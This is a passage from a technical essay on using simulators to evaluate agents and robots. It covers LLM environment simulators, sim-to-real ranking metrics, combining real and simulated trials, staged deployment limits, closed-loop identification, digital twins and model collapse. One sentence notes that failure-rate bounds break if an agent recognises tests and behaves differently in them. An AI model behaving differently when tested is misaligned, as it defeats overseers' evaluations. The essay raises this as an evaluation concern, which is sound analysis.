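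Other errors would matter. DeepSeek-V3.2 was asked to analyse Toyota's stock but also stored a complete, unrequested analysis of Sony. Four models rejected three valid wildlife sightings. One treated them as duplicates recorded within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart, and the other three treated valid latitudes as invalid.

The reply often gives no sign of such errors. For four of the seven models, 50 to 64 percent of the failures with three or more changes came with exactly the right reply. An agent in training would read that its call had succeeded and continue, even though the underlying data was false.

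The benchmark also supplies the correct state at every step, which a long simulation would not. A model that gets single changes right 81 percent of the time would get ten in a row right about 12 percent of the time if its errors were independent. Liu and colleagues trained a much smaller model specifically for the task. It scored 45.3 percent overall, slightly above the best large model's 42.3 percent, but it too was almost always wrong when a call made five changes.

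When the code is available, as it was in this benchmark, running it is safer. Language models are more useful when the original system is unavailable and only logs of its use remain. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) addresses that situation with a system called Trace2Env. A language model first turns the logs into a reference that lists the possible actions, recorded examples and the rules that seem to govern them. During a simulation, another model consults this reference and keeps a separate record of the current state. It proposes a reply and changes to the state, and a checking program accepts the changes only if they fit the known rules.

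The separate record tracks changes that leave no trace in the conversation. For example, deleting a file usually produces no output, but a later attempt to read that file has to produce an error. The system treats anything missing from the record as unknown, so it does not assume a file doesn't exist just because nobody has mentioned it.

Long and colleagues tested Trace2Env in nine environments. In seven of them, including command lines, websites and an online shop, it predicted the environment's next reply. GPT-5.2 graded the predictions for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and general quality, and Trace2Env beat ordinary prompting on all five. A language model's grade is limited evidence, because *EnvSimBench* shows that a reply can be right while the state behind it is wrong.

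The test in the other two environments, both text games, is more informative. Long and colleagues let an agent play inside the simulation and then replayed its actions in the real game. More of the actions were valid there than with ordinary prompting, which suggests Trace2Env kept better track of the state. This check requires access to the original environment, so a developer who has only the logs of a company's internal system could not run it.

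## Testing a trained agent before and during physical deployment

Real trials are slow, so engineers would like to use simulated scores to decide which policies to test on hardware. This works only if the simulated scores match the real ones closely enough.

### Measuring how well a simulator predicts reality

To check a simulator, an engineer runs several policies both in simulation and on the real robot. Let $S_i$ be the simulated success rate of policy $i$ and $R_i$ its real one, with averages $\bar S$ and $\bar R$. The most common measure is Pearson's correlation coefficient:

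$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)(S_i - \bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)^2}}$$

It equals 1 when the scores lie on a rising straight line and is near 0 when they have no linear relation.

An engineer who only wants to pick the best policy cares about the order of the scores. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which measures the cost of getting that order wrong:

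$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j} \; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\left[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\right]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest difference in real success between it and any policy wrongly ordered relative to it, then averages these differences over all $N$ policies. The average is 0 if the simulator ranks all the policies correctly.

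Suppose an engineer tests four policies in two simulators:

| Policy | Real success | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 78% |
| B | 60% | 35% | 52% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 58% |
| D | 20% | 10% | 22% |

Simulator X is off by 21 percentage points on average, but it ranks the policies correctly, so its MMRV is 0 and its correlation is 0.999. Simulator Y is off by only 5 points on average, but it swaps B and C, which differ by 10 points in reality. Its MMRV is therefore $(0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.05$, and its correlation is 0.96. X is better for choosing between policies but worse for deciding whether policy A is reliable enough to deploy, because it puts A's success rate at 50 percent.

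Spearman's rank correlation, another common measure, depends only on the order. It would be 0.8 whether a simulator swapped B with C or C with D, although the gap in real success between C and D is three times as large. MMRV would be 0.05 for the first swap and 0.15 for the second.

All these measures are shaky when there are few policies. Random scores would put four policies in the right order one time in 24.

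### Sliding along walls, and SIMPLER

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found that success rates in Habitat, a popular navigation simulator, barely predicted success rates in the real world. They scanned a laboratory room, loaded the scan into Habitat, and tested nine policies on the same routes in the real and simulated rooms, with 405 runs in each. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18. Nearly all the policies reached their goals almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely.

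One cause was that simulated robots in Habitat slid along walls when they hit them, and policies had learned to use this to cut corners. The real robot stopped on contact. Kadian and colleagues tested the same policies in the simulator with and without sliding and at eleven levels of motor noise. With sliding and noise off, the correlation rose to 0.844. On a score that also rewards short routes, the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell from nine to five out of 36.

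The simulated runs took less than a minute, compared with 40.5 hours for the real ones. But Kadian and colleagues picked the best of 22 settings using the same real runs they then reported, so 0.844 is probably too optimistic for new policies. Zero motor noise also worked best, which is suspicious because real motors are noisy. The researchers suggest that their noise model did not match the robot.

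SIMPLER is a set of simulated environments that Li and colleagues built to test robot-arm policies trained on real data. They tuned the simulated arm's controller until it reproduced recorded movements, placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, and matched the colours of the objects and the arm to the real ones. Across six policies and three kinds of task, simulated and real performance had an average correlation of 0.924 and an average mean maximum rank violation (MMRV, where lower is better) of 0.056. Ranking the policies by how well they predicted recorded human actions did much worse, with a correlation of 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375.

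SIMPLER also predicted that a policy could be sensitive to the robot arm's colours before anyone had tested this on hardware. In simulation, one policy's success rate ranged from 0 to 29.3 percent depending on the colours, while another policy was less sensitive. When the team later wrapped the real arm in gift paper, the first policy was again more sensitive.

Later tests of SIMPLER were less favourable. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a policy that did very poorly in SIMPLER at putting an eggplant in a sink but had a high success rate on the real robot. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) cites a study of five policies and 1,115 real trials in which SIMPLER's ranking of the policies agreed only weakly with their ranking on real robots. A good correlation between simulated and real results therefore applies to the policies, tasks and robot it was measured on, and a new generation of policies needs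 a new check.

### Tests against real trials since 2025

Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, built simulated copies of six real scenes from short videos. They ran four general robot policies 20 times each in every real scene and 50 times each in every copy. The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9 across the scenes and was lowest at 0.81. With only four policies, a correlation above 0.81 would occur in a single scene about one time in ten even if the simulated and real scores were unrelated (assuming normally distributed scores). Six scenes are much better evidence than one, though the same four policies appear in all of them.

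Before testing the policies in PolaRiS, Jain and colleagues briefly trained each one on a mix that included about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes, to adapt it to simulated images. The correlation between simulated and real performance was too low to rank the policies without this training, and it fell again with too much of it. So engineers who use PolaRiS test a slightly altered version of the policy that runs on the robot.

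The team also tested the same policies on LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark. Nearly all scored between 90 and 95 percent, although their real-world performance ranged from poor to good. Once every policy does well in a simulator, its scores can no longer be used to tell them apart, a problem Kadian and colleagues also had with Habitat.

Video world models can also serve as test environments. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) adapted the video model Veo 2 to a two-armed robot and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks. In familiar scenes, Veo ranked the eight versions correctly but predicted lower success rates than the real ones. When the team edited new objects, distractions or backgrounds into the scenes, Veo also predicted which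 changes would reduce the best policy's performance most.

The test episodes lasted only eight seconds, and people had to watch and score the videos. Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else. Other world models have done worse. In Jain and colleagues' test, an openly available model made clear ranking errors, with an MMRV of 0.22, and Hickok cites evidence that released models often predict success for attempts that failed in the real world.

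Hickok's own 2026 benchmark is a stronger test of sim-to-real transfer, because the policies had no real training data from the robot they ran on. It uses the SO-101, a 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150. Hickok ran four robot models and one language-model agent with the same network weights in simulation and on the real arm, in a place absent from the training data. The simulator ranked all five in the same order as the real trials but overestimated their success rates by 9 to 31 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ranking error (MMRV) ran from 0 to 0.169, so the perfect ranking could partly be luck. Even the real order is uncertain, since the agent succeeded in 29 of 45 real trials and one robot model in 24.

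Other 2026 results depend heavily on which comparisons go into the correlation. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 with 752 real picking trials, but less certain results for opening and closing things. *X2Real* (2026) compares tasks for a single policy, and its correlation falls from 0.96 on general tasks to 0.74 when all tasks are included. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 combinations of method and task because four methods per task give unstable rankings. But if stacking is harder than pushing in both simulation and reality, the pooled correlation can be high even when the simulator ranks the methods wrongly within each task.

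*Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) took a useful precaution: the person who scored four policies in 250 real runs did not know their simulated results.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

An engineer can estimate a policy's real success rate by using a small number of real trials to correct for the simulator's bias. Suppose a policy succeeds in 70 percent of 1,000 simulated trials. The engineer also runs 50 real trials and simulates the same 50 starting situations. The policy succeeds in 60 percent of the real trials and 72 percent of their simulated copies. The simulator overestimates success by 12 percentage points on these pairs, so the engineer lowers the original 70 percent estimate to 58 percent.

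The control-variate estimator is a general version of this correction. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, write it for $n$ pairs with real scores $F_i$ and simulated scores $G_i$, plus $k$ further simulated scores $G'_j$:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i - \beta G_i) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

The example above uses $\beta = 1$. Choosing $\beta$ to minimise the variance of the estimate gives

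$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\rho^2\right)\text{Var}(F)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the real and simulated scores of the paired trials. Real trials alone would give $\text{Var}(F)/n$. With 50 pairs, 1,000 extra simulations and $\rho = 0.8$, the variance falls by 61 percent, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 128 real trials. With $\rho = 0.3$, the 50 pairs are worth only about 55 real trials.

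This $\rho$ compares individual trials of one policy, while the $r$ in the earlier tests compared the average scores of different policies. A simulator can rank policies well and still not predict which grasps will fail.

The condition for saving trials depends on $\beta$. With the best $\beta$ and known variances, any correlation other than zero helps a little. With $\beta = 1$, even unlimited simulation helps only if

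$$\text{Var}(F - G) < \text{Var}(F)$$

If real and simulated scores vary by the same amount, the simulations remove more noise than the correction adds only when the correlation between the scores, $\rho$, is above 0.5.

Luo and colleagues combined real and simulated drives to evaluate a self-driving car at intersections. They had 138 real drives, a simulated reconstruction of each, and 781 more simulated drives. The correlation between real and simulated distances to the nearest vehicle was 0.995, and the combined estimate was as precise as one from 807 real drives. On a four-legged robot, the correlation between real and simulated speed errors was 0.07, and 400 extra simulations barely improved the estimate. The team then used some of the pairs of real and simulated runs to train a network that predicted the real error from the simulated one and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation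 to 0.62, but those pairs were no longer available for the estimate, and its variance fell by only about 6 percent.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) obtained smaller savings on robot arms in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. With 60 pairs, simulation replaced over 25 percent of real trials for a policy with a correlation of 0.72, and over 20 percent for another with a correlation of 0.59. When they tested the second policy only from easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation did not help.

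Their method uses $\beta = 1$ and gives confidence intervals that are valid for any number of trials, as long as the trials are drawn at random from the conditions of interest. They warn that control-variate intervals can be too narrow because the variance is estimated from a small sample. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) includes the same kind of correction in a testing procedure for fine manipulation.

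### From bench tests to normal operation

Engineers usually introduce a policy in stages, so that early mistakes do little damage. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, they connect some real components to a simulation of the rest. For example, they can run the policy on the robot's own computer with simulated sensor readings to check whether the computer produces each action in time. Jain and colleagues instead combined a robot arm's real movements with simulated images. They concluded that most of the difference between their simulated and real results came from the images.

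The first full tests take place under restrictions, such as low speed, an enclosed area, or an operator with a stop button. Kadian and colleagues ended any run after 40 collisions to protect the robot, and their safety rules required a person to watch. *AutoEval* describes a system that automates some of this work by running and scoring real trials, which reduces the evaluators' working time by more than 99 percent.

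Some limits stay in place during normal operation. A separate program checks each command and blocks or replaces it if it would exceed a permitted speed, force or position. The program has to act early enough for the robot to stop. A robot moving at speed $v$, with a delay $\tau$ and a braking rate $a$, travels $v\tau + v^2/(2a)$ before it stops. At half a metre per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the robot travels about 11 centimetres, so a program that intervened only 5 centimetres from a person's hand would act too late.

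These interventions also count in the results. In *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), which tests the language model GPT-6 Astra on robot arms, a trial counts as a failure if the arm's protective stop triggers. Otherwise a policy could seem safe because something else kept preventing its mistakes.

Engineers can also continue training on the robot itself. The policy starts from what it learned in simulation, so it needs fewer real attempts than an untrained one. But the limits have to stay active, because the policy has to try actions whose results are uncertain. Each update also produces an untested policy, so engineers need to repeat at least some of the earlier trials before relaxing the limits.

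### A plasma controller that could not practise on the machine

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma hot enough for nuclear fusion research. If the controller loses control of the plasma, the experiment ends within moments and the machine may be damaged. Experiments are also short and scarce, so learning by trial and error on the machine is impractical.

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation for the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. Each policy read 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. During training, the team varied uncertain plasma properties and penalised the policy or ended the attempt when the plasma entered conditions the simulator was known to model poorly. The policy therefore learned to keep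 the plasma in conditions where the simulator was more reliable.

On the real machine, an ordinary controller started each plasma and handed control at a set time to the learned policy, which ran without further training. In one experiment the policy's average error in the plasma's shape was less than a centimetre, and in others it held unusual configurations, including two separate plasmas at once. There were too few experiments to give a useful failure rate.

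In 2023, Tracey and colleagues reported policies that controlled plasma shape up to 65 percent more accurately and trained at least three times faster on new tasks. They ran some of these policies on TCV. At the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, Jaemin Seo and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict tearing instabilities, which can end a plasma suddenly, from records of past plasmas, including ones that failed. They then used it to train a controller to keep the predicted risk low while maintaining high pressure.

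### Rare failures

A series of successful trials says little about rare failures. If a policy fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95 percent upper bound:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. At 95 percent confidence, the true failure rate could still be almost 10 percent after 30 trials without a failure, and 1 percent after 300. The exact formula is better for very small samples. *LLM4Robot-Bench* gives each task three trials, so by the exact formula a task with no successes could still have a true success rate of up to 63 percent.

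Showing that a policy fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At six minutes each, the time Kadian and colleagues needed for one real run, the trials would take 375 eight-hour days. This bound on the failure rate holds only if the tests resemble normal use. Three hundred successful walks across a dry laboratory floor do not show how often a robot would fall on ice. The bound also fails if an agent recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

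Simulation can help find rare failures. Choromanski and colleagues used Veo to create risky scenes, such as a person's hand near a block. When told to grab the block quickly, the simulated robot touched the hand. The real robot did the same when the team rebuilt the scene with props. A search like this shows that a failure can happen but not how often it will, which also depends on how often such scenes occur in normal use.

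Luo and colleagues note that their method of combining real and simulated trials estimates averages, so it may also miss safety problems that occur only in some conditions. If 100 real trials all succeed, the estimated variance of the real scores is zero, and the control-variate formula gives a margin of error of zero, although the real failure rate could be 3 percent.

The most serious failures may come from something the simulator leaves out. If the simulated failure rate is one in a million, but a joint on the real robot comes loose once in 10,000 trials, the simulated rate is too low by a factor of about 100. There is still about a 90 percent chance that the joint would not come loose in a thousand real trials.

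## Rebuilding the simulator from data the agent produced

A robot in daily use soon logs more data than engineers collect in planned tests, so engineers often refit the simulator to these logs. The logs are closed-loop data because the robot's policy chose the actions. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) calls normal operation probably the most common source of such data, and its examples include factories, heating systems and water supply.

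Suppose a delivery robot can take route A or route B, and its simulator predicts 4 minutes for A and 6 for B, so the policy takes A. If A really takes 7 minutes, the engineer can correct the simulator from the logs, and the retrained policy switches to B. But if A really takes 4 minutes and B would take only 3, the robot never drives B, so the engineer has no data to correct the prediction for B. Refitting therefore tends to remove errors that make an option look too good, because the policy tries that option, but not errors that make an option look too bad. Meanwhile, the simulator's average error on recorded trips keeps falling, because all of those trips are on route A.

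### Different systems, identical logs

A refitted simulator can also be wrong about situations the robot enters every day, if the policy always responds to them in the same way. Take a robot arm that a weak spring pulls towards its rest position. Let $y(t)$ be its distance from that position and $u(t)$ the motor command, with

$$y(t+1) = a\,y(t) + b\,u(t)$$

The true values are $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.5$. Without the motor, 90 percent of the distance remains after each step. The controller uses $u = -ky$ with $k = 0.8$, so

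$$y(t+1) = (a - bk)\,y(t) = 0.5\,y(t)$$

An engineer who has only the logs can work out that $a - 0.8b = 0.5$ but cannot separate $a$ from $b$. The pairs $(1.3, 1)$ and $(0.5, 0)$ fit every recorded step as well as the true pair does. They disagree about every other controller:

| Gain $k$ | Distance left after one step: true system | Model (1.3, 1) | Model (0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (motor off) | 90% | 130% | 50% |
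| 0.8 (as logged) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.3 | 25% | 0% | 50% |

In the model $(0.5, 0)$ the motor has no effect, so an engineer who trusts it would switch the motor off to save power. They would expect an arm 10 centimetres out of place to be within 0.1 millimetres of its rest position after ten steps, but it would still be 3.5 centimetres away. An engineer who trusts $(1.3, 1)$ would choose a gain of 1.3 and expect the arm to return in a single step, but it would still be 2.5 centimetres away.

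More data of the same kind would not help, even if random bumps kept moving the arm. *System Identification, Lecture 8* (Pelckmans, 2010) gives the same example with noise, and the fit has no unique solution. In the notation used here, the pair $(a + k\gamma,\, b + \gamma)$ fits equally well for every number $\gamma$.

### Deliberate variation and its cost

The engineer can remove the ambiguity by changing the gain part of the time. At $k = 1.2$ the arm keeps 30 percent of its distance per step, so $a - 1.2b = 0.3$. Together with $a - 0.8b = 0.5$, this gives $b = 0.5$ and $a = 0.9$.

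Another remedy is to add a random number $v(t)$ to each command, so that $u = -0.8y + v$. The next position then contains a term $b\,v(t)$ that is independent of the current position, and the engineer can estimate $b$ from it.

A more complex controller can sometimes make added noise unnecessary. In *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems*, Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković (2009) call an experiment informative if no two different models in the chosen family give the same predictions for it. They show that a sufficiently complex controller can make the data informative without added noise if the family includes the true system. For example, if the arm's controller also used the previous position, two moments with the same $y(t)$ could have different commands, and comparing them would show the command's effect. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström showed in 1977 that standard methods give correct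 estimates in a number of feedback cases, and that feedback does not always make the estimates less accurate.

Added variation makes the robot perform worse while it learns. Suppose a command of 1 moves the arm by $b$ millimetres, random bumps move it by about 1 millimetre per step, and the added variation $v$ has a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the arm's position rises by 25 percent, and after 100 steps the typical error in the estimate of $b$ is 0.1. With variation a tenth as large, the variance rises by only 0.25 percent, but the same accuracy takes 10,000 steps. In a robot experiment in *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025), the stronger of two levels of added variation pushed the robot further off its intended path.

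A rough calculation shows how much variation is worthwhile. Let $S$ be the total variation added over time, that is, the sum of the squared random commands. The cost of adding it is proportional to $S$. The squared error in the estimate of $b$ is proportional to $1/S$, and so is the loss per step from using a slightly wrong controller. Over $T$ steps the total is therefore about

$$S + \frac{T}{S}$$

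if both constants equal 1. This is smallest at $S = \sqrt{T}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{T}$. For 10,000 steps the best total is 200, while adding ten times too much or too little variation costs about 1,010.

*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) proves that this square-root growth in regret is the best possible in general for linear systems with quadratic costs, apart from logarithmic factors. Regret is the extra cost compared with a controller that knew the system from the start. A simple method achieves this growth by repeatedly refitting the model, using the best controller for it, and adding random noise to the commands. *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems* (2021) proves a related limit. If the regret during learning stays below $R$, the final controller's expected excess cost is at least of order $1/R$, because a nearly optimal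 controller rarely takes the actions that would improve the model.

Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the regret incurred while learning. If the engineer already knows that $b = 0.5$, the original logs are enough to find $a$. *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently* (Cassel, Cohen and Koren, 2020) shows that regret can then grow only with the square of the logarithm of $T$. When only $b$ is unknown, the same rate is possible if the best controller meets a certain condition. Without that condition, square-root regret is unavoidable. A condition is necessary because if the arm's best gain were zero, the motor would never run, and the logs would contain no information about $b$.

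Varied data does not help if the sensors miss the effect that matters. *Expected Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets* (Liu, 2026) gives an example in which the controller's cost depends on a hidden quantity that its commands affect but its sensor never registers. The logs look the same whatever the unknown parameter is, so regret grows in proportion to time. Liu proves that this cannot happen in such linear systems when the cost depends only on the measured output and the commands.

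### Alternating data collection and refitting

Engineers have long handled this problem by testing a controller, collecting data where it fails, and refitting the model. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) turned this practice into a procedure with a guarantee.

In each round, the engineer collects new transitions from the real system. About half come from an exploration distribution $\nu$, a fixed mix of states and actions such as those in an expert's demonstrations. The rest come from running the current policy. The engineer adds all the new transitions to the earlier data, fits a model to the whole set and computes a good policy for that model. The SuperMimic loop described earlier is similar, but it discards old data and explores only by adding noise to the current policy's actions.

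To state the guarantee, let $C(\pi)$ be a policy's expected discounted total cost in the real system. The best policy $\hat\pi$ from all the rounds satisfies, for any comparison policy $\pi'$,

$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi') + \varepsilon_{\text{plan}} + c\,H\,(\varepsilon_{\text{model}} + \varepsilon_{\text{regret}})$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}$ accounts for imperfect planning within the models. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the smallest average prediction error that any model in the chosen family can reach on the combined data. With a suitable fitting method, $\varepsilon_{\text{regret}}$ shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. $H$ is the range of the costs times $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, the factor from the simulation lemma. $c$ measures how well the exploration data cover what $\pi'$ does. If $\pi'$ spends 20 percent of its time in a situation that makes up 1 percent of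 the exploration data, $c$ is at least 20.

Fitting a model only once gives a weaker guarantee because old data may not cover what the new policy does. In the alternating procedure, the next fit includes data collected with the new policy.

The real system does not have to belong to the family of models, which is an advantage over the result of Bazanella and colleagues. But some model in the family has to predict the combined data well, planning has to succeed, and $\nu$ has to cover what good policies do. The real system also has to respond the same way to a given action in a given state in every round. Like the simulation lemma, the bound is loose. It applies to the best policy of the series, not necessarily the last one, and it does not limit the damage that early policies do while collecting data.

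Ross and Bagnell tested the procedure on a simulated helicopter, which stood in for the real system. It beat one-off fitting at hovering and at an aerobatic manoeuvre with each of the three exploration distributions they tried. In the two hovering tests, one-off fitting worked well with only one of the three. An earlier method that used expert data only in the first round improved at first and then stalled. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to a lack of exploration, so they add exploration data in every round. Otherwise the policy's own data can outweigh the rest, and the route A problem returns.

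### Digital twins as a continuous loop

A digital twin repeats the cycle of measuring, refitting and acting for as long as the system runs. Zhang (2026), in *Digital Twins Need Feedback*, describes it with two operators. If $\hat S_t$ is the twin's state and $o_t$ the latest observation, then

$$\hat S_t = U(\hat S_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = D(\hat S_t)$$

$U$ updates the twin, and $D$ turns the twin's state into a decision $a_t$ that affects the physical system. A system with $U$ but not $D$, such as a dashboard of daily hospital visits, is a shadow. If a system has only $D$, it is an open-loop protocol.

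If $D$ is a fixed rule, a twin's records have the same weakness as the arm's logs. Suppose a twin orders maintenance whenever a pump's estimated wear reaches 60 percent. Its data will contain no pumps with more wear than that, so the operator cannot use the data to learn whether 80 percent would be safe. Zhang argues that developers have to validate a twin's actions as well as its predictions. The model $(0.5, 0)$ shows why, since it predicts the logged behaviour perfectly, but acting on it would mean switching off a useful motor.

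Zhang's main example is EpiToMe, a system for epilepsy care whose physical counterpart is the whole process of treating patients, including tests, reports and case conferences. It receives clinical events and sends back checklists and alerts about missing steps. These alerts can change which tests patients receive, and so what data the system gets next. Zhang reports that time spent documenting case conferences fell by 74.4 percent and completed surgical evaluations grew nearly fourfold without extra staff. Zhang does not compare these results with clinics that lacked the system, so other changes may have contributed.

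*Agentic Digital Twins* (Burr, Enzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a twin that makes its own decisions can change the system it models. If a twin adjusts a factory's machines towards its own model of optimal production, the factory comes to match the model. Close agreement between the two is then weaker evidence that the model was right to begin with than it would be for an ordinary model.

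Zhang accepts a human decision as part of the loop, but Burr and colleagues say that "digital shadow" may be the better name for many tools whose recommendations a person has to carry out. They point out that such tools can still change the system. A navigation app that sends drivers off a congested motorway can create a new traffic jam elsewhere, even though each driver is free to ignore it.

Choosing what to measure can have lasting effects as well. Burr and colleagues give the example of a city twin that models flood risk but not vulnerability to heat. Planners then build flood defences, later assessments record the improvement, and heat remains outside the model. They call this kind of self-confirmation performative lock-in. The paper explains how lock-in could happen but doesn't show how common it is, because its traffic calculations come from a toy model and most of its examples are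 hypothetical.

### Driving logs and drivers who react

Developers of self-driving cars can reuse the logs of a whole fleet. The simplest way is log replay, in which the simulated car follows a new policy while every other road user repeats its recorded movements. This works well as long as the new policy stays close to what the original car did.

Suppose that in the log a car was following 20 metres behind the automated car, both travelling at 15 metres per second. The new policy slows to 10 metres per second. In the replay, the car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits the automated car about four seconds later, though a real driver would probably have braked. Replay can also hide danger. If a driver in the log stopped because the automated car had moved into a junction, the replayed driver stops even when the new policy waits. A policy that trains on such replays may learn that other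 drivers give way for no reason.

Reactive simulation replaces the recordings with simulated drivers. A common rule, the intelligent driver model, makes each car accelerate or brake according to its speed, the gap ahead and how fast that gap is closing. When both cars travel at speed $v$, the desired gap is

$$s^* = s_0 + vT$$

where $s_0$ is the gap at standstill and $T$ is a time in seconds. With $s_0 = 2$ metres and $T = 1.5$ seconds, a driver at 15 metres per second wants a gap of 24.5 metres. With $T = 1.2$, the gap is 20 metres. Real drivers vary, so a simulator needs a range of such values or a model that learns different driving styles from logs. A learned model has the closed-loop problem again: if the fleet's cars never forced their way into a lane, the logs do not show how people respond when one does.

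Human drivers may also treat automated cars differently from other cars. *MetaFollower* (2024) describes a study in which Wen and colleagues used Waymo's data to compare people following automated cars with people following human drivers. Behind automated cars, people kept smaller time headways, so they passed a given point sooner after the car in front. Their driving was also less volatile, and their time to collision, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, was longer. Time to collision can be longer despite the smaller headway because a follower can be close to the car ahead without closing in on it quickly.

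The comparison does not prove that people changed their behaviour because the car was automated. If automated cars brake and accelerate more gently, people might follow any equally gentle driver the same way. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) cites a paper on alternative explanations for the shorter headways. A better test would compare followers behind automated and human-driven cars that move alike.

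How a simulator should model this effect depends on its cause. If people respond to the car's gentle driving, a reactive model fitted to ordinary traffic may already predict the effect. If they respond to knowing that the car is automated, the simulator needs to model drivers differently near automated cars, and those drivers' behaviour may change as they get used to the cars. This change would violate Ross and Bagnell's assumption that the system always responds in the same way. The fleet's recordings may also be unrepresentative. Developers can check this by comparing them with independent recordings, as *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) does.

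### Models trained on their own output

Even a biased driving log records how real people and machines responded. But when a generative model, such as a video world model, produces the training data for its successor, those data add no information about the world. Errors can then build up from one generation to the next, a decline that researchers call model collapse.

Rare events are especially likely to disappear. Suppose a child runs into the road in 1 percent of real driving clips. If a model copies this frequency exactly and generates 100 clips, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them show a child running into the road. If none do, a successor that trains only on those clips and copies their frequencies will never show it, and neither will any later model trained the same way.

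Averages drift as well. Suppose each model in a series estimates the average gap between cars from $n$ clips generated by the model before it, and the gaps have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Every generation adds a new random error to the old ones, so after $g$ generations the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{g\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

With $\sigma = 5$ metres and $n = 100$, the typical error is 0.5 metres in the first generation, which trains on real clips, and 2.5 metres in the 25th.

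Keeping real data in the mix limits this drift. If 10 percent of each generation's clips are new real ones, each round reduces the inherited error by a tenth, and the typical error levels off at about 1.1 metres. Alternatively, developers can keep the original real clips and all the generated ones, and add each new batch to the collection. The batch in generation $g$ then makes up only $1/g$ of the data, so its random error counts for only $1/g$ as much. The variance becomes

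$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2^2} + \frac{1}{3^2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{g^2}\right)$$

which never exceeds $1.65\,\sigma^2/n$. The typical error stays below 0.65 metres, even though the share of real clips keeps shrinking. Any rare event in the original clips also remains in the collection.

These calculations include only sampling error. A neural network also makes systematic mistakes, such as the false changes that the language-model simulators made to stored data, and a successor trained on its output can copy them. People or programs can filter out bad examples if they have an independent way to recognise them, such as running the code that a language model was imitating. Old real data does not help when the world has changed. For example, clips recorded before a fleet arrived cannot show how people drive around it.

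## When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasting is impossible because people react to forecasts. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) summarise his reasoning in the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, a forecast with enough authority and reach sets off economic activity that changes the outcome. For example, if a ministry forecasts a wheat shortage, farmers may plant more wheat and prevent it. Weather forecasters don't have this problem because expecting rain doesn't affect whether it falls.

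### Forecasts that come true after publication

Two papers answered this argument in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon wrote about elections, where a poll can attract voters to the leader or to the underdog. All three looked for a forecast that would still be right after people had reacted to it.

Let $\hat y$ be the published forecast and $R(\hat y)$ the outcome that follows, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast comes true if $R(\hat y) = \hat y$. At least one such forecast exists if $R$ is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The difference $R(\hat y) - \hat y$ cannot be negative at $\hat y = 0$, because no outcome lies below 0, or positive at $\hat y = 1$, because no outcome lies above 1. The difference is also continuous, so it must equal zero somewhere on the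 scale. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of several quantities at once.

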